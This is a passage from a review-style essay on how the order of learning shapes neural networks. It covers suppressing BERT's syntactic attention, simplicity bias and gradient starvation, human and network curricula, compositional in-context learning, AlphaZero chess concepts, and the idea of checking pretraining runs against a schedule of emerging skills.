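In experiments on language models and image classifiers, researchers have held back an early skill, added an easy feature or rearranged the training examples, then checked what the network learned afterwards. No study described so far has run a comparable experiment on AlphaZero, altering its training data to see whether the order of learning changes.

### Suppressing an early syntactic pattern

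In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) intervened in the training of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. During ordinary training, some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in grammatical links, such as that between a verb and its object. They measured this by testing how well the attention weights predicted which word each word depends on.

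The pattern appeared abruptly, at the start of a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Soon afterwards, the model began to improve on BLiMP, a test that pairs each grammatical sentence with a nearly identical ungrammatical one and checks which the model rates as more likely. This sequence suggests that the grammatical ability depended on the attention pattern, but the two could also have had a common cause. To find out, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

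$$L = L_{\text{fill-in}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i,j)$$

$D(i)$ is the set of words that depend on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the pattern and a negative one promotes it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were as follows (GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks):

| Attention to grammatical links | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
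|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the pattern is necessary for complex grammar is a little strong. Guessing scores 0.50 on BLiMP, so the suppressed model kept about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over chance, and they acknowledge that it eventually developed other ways to represent some of these abilities. The penalty may also have blocked attention that was useful for reasons unrelated to grammar. The damage is specific to syntax only if an equal penalty on attention to other nearby words does less harm.

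Promoting the pattern sped up early progress but left the model with the worst loss of the four and no better at grammar. The researchers infer that the pattern competes with some other useful strategy. When they suppressed the pattern, the loss fell sharply at about 6,000 steps, earlier than in ordinary training. They think this drop is when the model found the other strategy.

The effect depended on when the suppression ended. When the researchers lifted it after 3,000 steps, the attention pattern arrived sooner than usual and was stronger. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the pattern, until eventually the sudden rise never came. The models did worst when the suppression ended in the middle of the change, at about 6,000 steps. It seems that BERT could not learn the alternative first and the syntactic pattern second, so the order was not freely reversible, at least in this case.

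The benefit of brief suppression is less impressive. It lowered the loss by about 1%, but this improvement was no longer significant in longer runs, and the differences on the other two tests were not significant.

### Easy features that block harder ones

Learning one thing early may also stop a network from learning another at all. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built images with a handwritten digit stacked above a photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Either half was enough to classify nearly every image, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

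Shah and colleagues found that networks of four different designs, trained on the combined images, used only the digit. Shuffling the photographs between images barely changed the networks' outputs, but when the digits were shuffled, the networks did no better than chance.

The digits were never wrong, so the networks did not need the photographs. A second experiment therefore made the simple feature less reliable than the complex ones. Each input had 50 numbers. A single cut-off on one of them gave the right class 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 gave the right class every time, but the classes alternated across seven bands of its values, so using it required several cut-offs.

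The networks still relied on the simple feature. They scored about 94–95% on new examples, and about 50% when the researchers scrambled that feature. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the simple feature learned the complex features and scored 100%. The networks with the simple feature scored 98% or more on their training examples, which is higher than that feature alone allows, so they had probably memorised the exceptions instead of learning a better rule.

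Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested how reliable an easy feature must be for a network to favour it over a more reliable but harder one. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied the reliability of the easy, linear one. The network already favoured the easy feature when it matched the label only 80% of the time. In separate experiments with images, networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture when both features in a pair predicted the label perfectly. Probes could also read colour most easily from untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture. Researchers can therefore use readability before training to measure how easy a feature is, which avoids choosing a definition of simplicity to fit the result.

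Both studies mainly examined trained networks, so they show which feature the network ended up relying on, not when it learned each one. The link to timing comes from an account of what happens to the gradient. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) discusses a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network can get every answer right by following the arrows, which leaves it no errors from which to learn chess.

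In a classifier with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the usual loss for an output $\hat{y}$ is $\log(1 + e^{-y\hat{y}})$. The strength of the push on the output is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,y\hat{y}}}$$

At the start of training, $\hat{y}$ is near zero and the push is 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised $y\hat{y}$ to 5, the push is about 0.007, or 75 times weaker, and any other feature in the same example has only this weaker push to make it grow. For two overlapping features in the lazy regime, Pezeshki and colleagues prove, with some approximations, that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a similar effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones.

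If this account is right, preventing the network from becoming very confident should let it learn the harder feature. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by replacing the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Colour matched the label in 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy and the new penalty gave 68.4%, not far below the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images.

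The network with the new penalty had still learned colour. On coloured images with no digit, it did as badly as the ordinary network (9.4%). But it had also learned shape. The 68.4% is somewhat optimistic because the researchers tuned their settings on the test images.

It is less clear how often complete blocking happens outside such designs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because features had no general definition. They define features rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer. However, *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that simplicity bias can do harm even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, if one group of examples is more complex for the network than another.

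Chess is probably a poor setting for complete blocking. Material leaves many results unexplained, so AlphaZero still had errors to learn from, and king safety did gain weight after material. AlphaZero also trained continually on new games, so it had less opportunity to memorise exceptions.

### Simple-to-complex training in people and networks

A curriculum changes the order of the examples instead of the loss. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared its effects on people and small networks. In the first experiment, 207 people learned to sort cartoon bugs into good and bad. The eight bugs combined two versions each of wings, antennae and body pattern. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of them, and the other two were exceptions.

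Everyone saw 240 bugs in five blocks, with the same number of exceptions overall. In the simple-to-complex group, the share of exceptions rose from none in the first block to half in the last. In the complex-to-simple group it fell to none, and in the third group it stayed at a quarter. For each person, the researchers trained a two-layer network on the same sequence of bugs. They then used the answers in a final test to infer which strategy each learner was using.

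| Order of training | People using the rule and the exceptions | Networks using the rule and the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple to complex | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Constant mixture | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Complex to simple | 19.4% | 29.2% |

With a constant mixture, both people and networks tended to learn the rule first. Early in training they did worse than chance on the exceptions, as expected if they were applying the rule to every bug.

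The simple-to-complex order made people more likely to go from using only the rule in one block to using the rule and the exceptions in the next. The odds of this change were 2.23 times as high as under the other two orders combined (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 4.24). Combining the other orders slightly overstates the curriculum's benefit. The raw rates were 39.0% for simple-to-complex, 30.4% for the constant mixture and 0 out of 13 for complex-to-simple. Against the constant mixture alone, the odds ratio from these rates is only about 1.5, though unlike the published figure it isn't adjusted for block. The final test is a cleaner comparison, and the simple-to-complex order's advantage over the constant mixture on it was 20.8 percentage points, with a wide interval of 4.0 to 36.1.

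The curriculum made people more accurate on both kinds of bug, but networks improved by 7.1 points on the exceptions and lost 2.4 points on the bugs that followed the rule. That loss came from what the networks had seen last. When Rubruck and colleagues gave every network an extra block with the usual mixture, the loss disappeared, and the gain on the exceptions shrank but remained.

The extra block also removed the disadvantage networks had after complex-to-simple training. That training starts with the exceptions, which is the closest the study comes to reversing the natural order, and it seems to have done the networks no lasting harm.

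The networks resemble people partly because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of random errors to match human accuracy. The second experiment is a better test because it kept the learning rate and noise unchanged. In it, 1,027 new participants first practised on different bugs. One group learned a rule about a single feature, and the other learned a rule that required combining two. The researchers expected the first group to learn to ignore more of each bug's features and therefore to need the curriculum more.

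The results agreed. Both people and networks gained more from the curriculum after single-feature practice than after two-feature practice. In people, the curriculum raised the share using both the rule and the exceptions by the last block from 41.7% to 78.8% after single-feature practice, and from 51.4% to 73.4% after two-feature practice. In networks, the gains on exceptions were 5.1 and 1.8 points, respectively. The difference between the networks' gains disappeared when the researchers froze the hidden layer, so it depended on changes in the networks' internal representations.

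These findings seem to conflict with a suggestion by Chen and colleagues that simple data early in training would encourage simplistic strategies and hurt later performance. They extrapolated that from the attention experiments, but a task with eight possible inputs is also a weak guide to language. Rubruck and colleagues themselves note that curricula have often helped neural networks only modestly or not at all.

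### Components before their combination

A single input can also contain a curriculum. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to work out a function from examples in the prompt. The function was the remainder when $b^{a^x}$ is divided by 59. If $a = 2$, $b = 6$ and $x = 2$, the first step gives $2^2 = 4$ and the second gives $6^4 = 1296$, which leaves a remainder of 57.

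In one version of training, each prompt gave examples of $a^x$, then of $b^x$, then of the combination. In the other, each prompt covered only one of these tasks, though the model saw the same kinds of example equally often overall. On new pairs of $a$ and $b$, models trained with all three tasks in each prompt made fewer errors. They could often answer the first combined question before the prompt had given any combined example.

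Probes could read the intermediate result from these models, best in the fifth and sixth of eight layers, but much less well from the other models. When Lee and colleagues gave component examples with the wrong $a$ and $b$, models trained on prompts with few combined examples failed completely. Those trained on prompts with 16 combined examples recovered slightly, so they had also learned to infer the combination directly.

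This gives stronger evidence that the components mattered than the timing of composite tasks in language models does, because wrong components led to wrong answers. But it concerns the order of examples within a prompt, so it doesn't show that a network has to learn the components earlier in training.

### Finding new chess concepts in the training history

Researchers have also used the order as a tool. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) compared two versions of AlphaZero to extract chess concepts that people lack. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, which gives the stronger one an expected score of about 61% against the weaker. The researchers kept only positions where the two preferred different moves.

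For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with worse lines it rejected. They then looked for a concept vector, a sparse set of weights that made the weighted sum of the network's activations higher all along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the comparison. The vector represents whatever the better line has more of, and no one has to name that concept beforehand.

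Many such vectors describe familiar ideas or fit only one position, so the researchers tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn them. For each concept, they chose the latest checkpoint that agreed with the final version on less than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained this checkpoint on some of the positions and tested it on others, which removed 97.6% of the concepts. A second filter kept only concepts that could be reconstructed better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. It removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original concepts.

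Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that exemplified the surviving concepts. After studying examples of AlphaZero's moves, all four found its moves more often than before. This is encouraging, but four players are a small sample, and practice alone can improve results in a second round.

The training history is useful but limited evidence of when a network learned a concept. If two late versions disagree on a move, the preferred move changed late in training, but the network may have learned the concept behind it earlier. A network can also learn a concept late because it is rare rather than deep. The teaching test is more informative about timing, since it identifies a checkpoint that plays the concept's positions badly but can learn to play them well. Students needed 50 passes through a small set of examples to reach a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 epochs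 of self-play.

### Checking a training run against a schedule

If skills emerge in a stable order, developers could use it to monitor pretraining. They would record when each skill appears in several healthy runs, then test a new run at every checkpoint and investigate if a skill is late or missing. Because the loss is an average, these tests could in principle reveal a problem that is hard to see in the loss.

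Existing results support part of the proposal. The Implicit Curriculum results show a broadly similar order across models from different developers, and the fifty Pythia runs went through their main changes at similar times. But these studies did not test whether a departure from the schedule reveals a fault earlier or more reliably than the loss does, which is what matters for monitoring.

The closest evidence, from the BERT experiments, is mixed. When Chen and colleagues suppressed the attention pattern throughout training, monitoring would have shown that it never made its usual sudden rise, but the higher loss would also have revealed the problem. Reaching a milestone early did not reliably indicate a better model. Promoting the pattern and briefly suppressing it both made it appear earlier, but they had opposite effects on the loss at 100,000 steps.

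False alarms would be a problem. If each of 91 tasks has a 5% chance of falling outside its normal range in a healthy run, four or five will do so on average. A delay across a group of related skills would therefore be more informative than a single late skill, which could easily be due to chance. Developers would also need reference runs from models of a similar size, because stronger models learn many skills sooner. They would need to keep testing skills after they first appear, since the smaller Pythia models lost some of their accuracy later in training.

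A direct test would introduce known faults, such as corrupted text or a badly chosen learning rate, into some training runs but not others. People who did not know which runs were faulty would then try to identify them, one group using the loss and the other using the schedule of skills.
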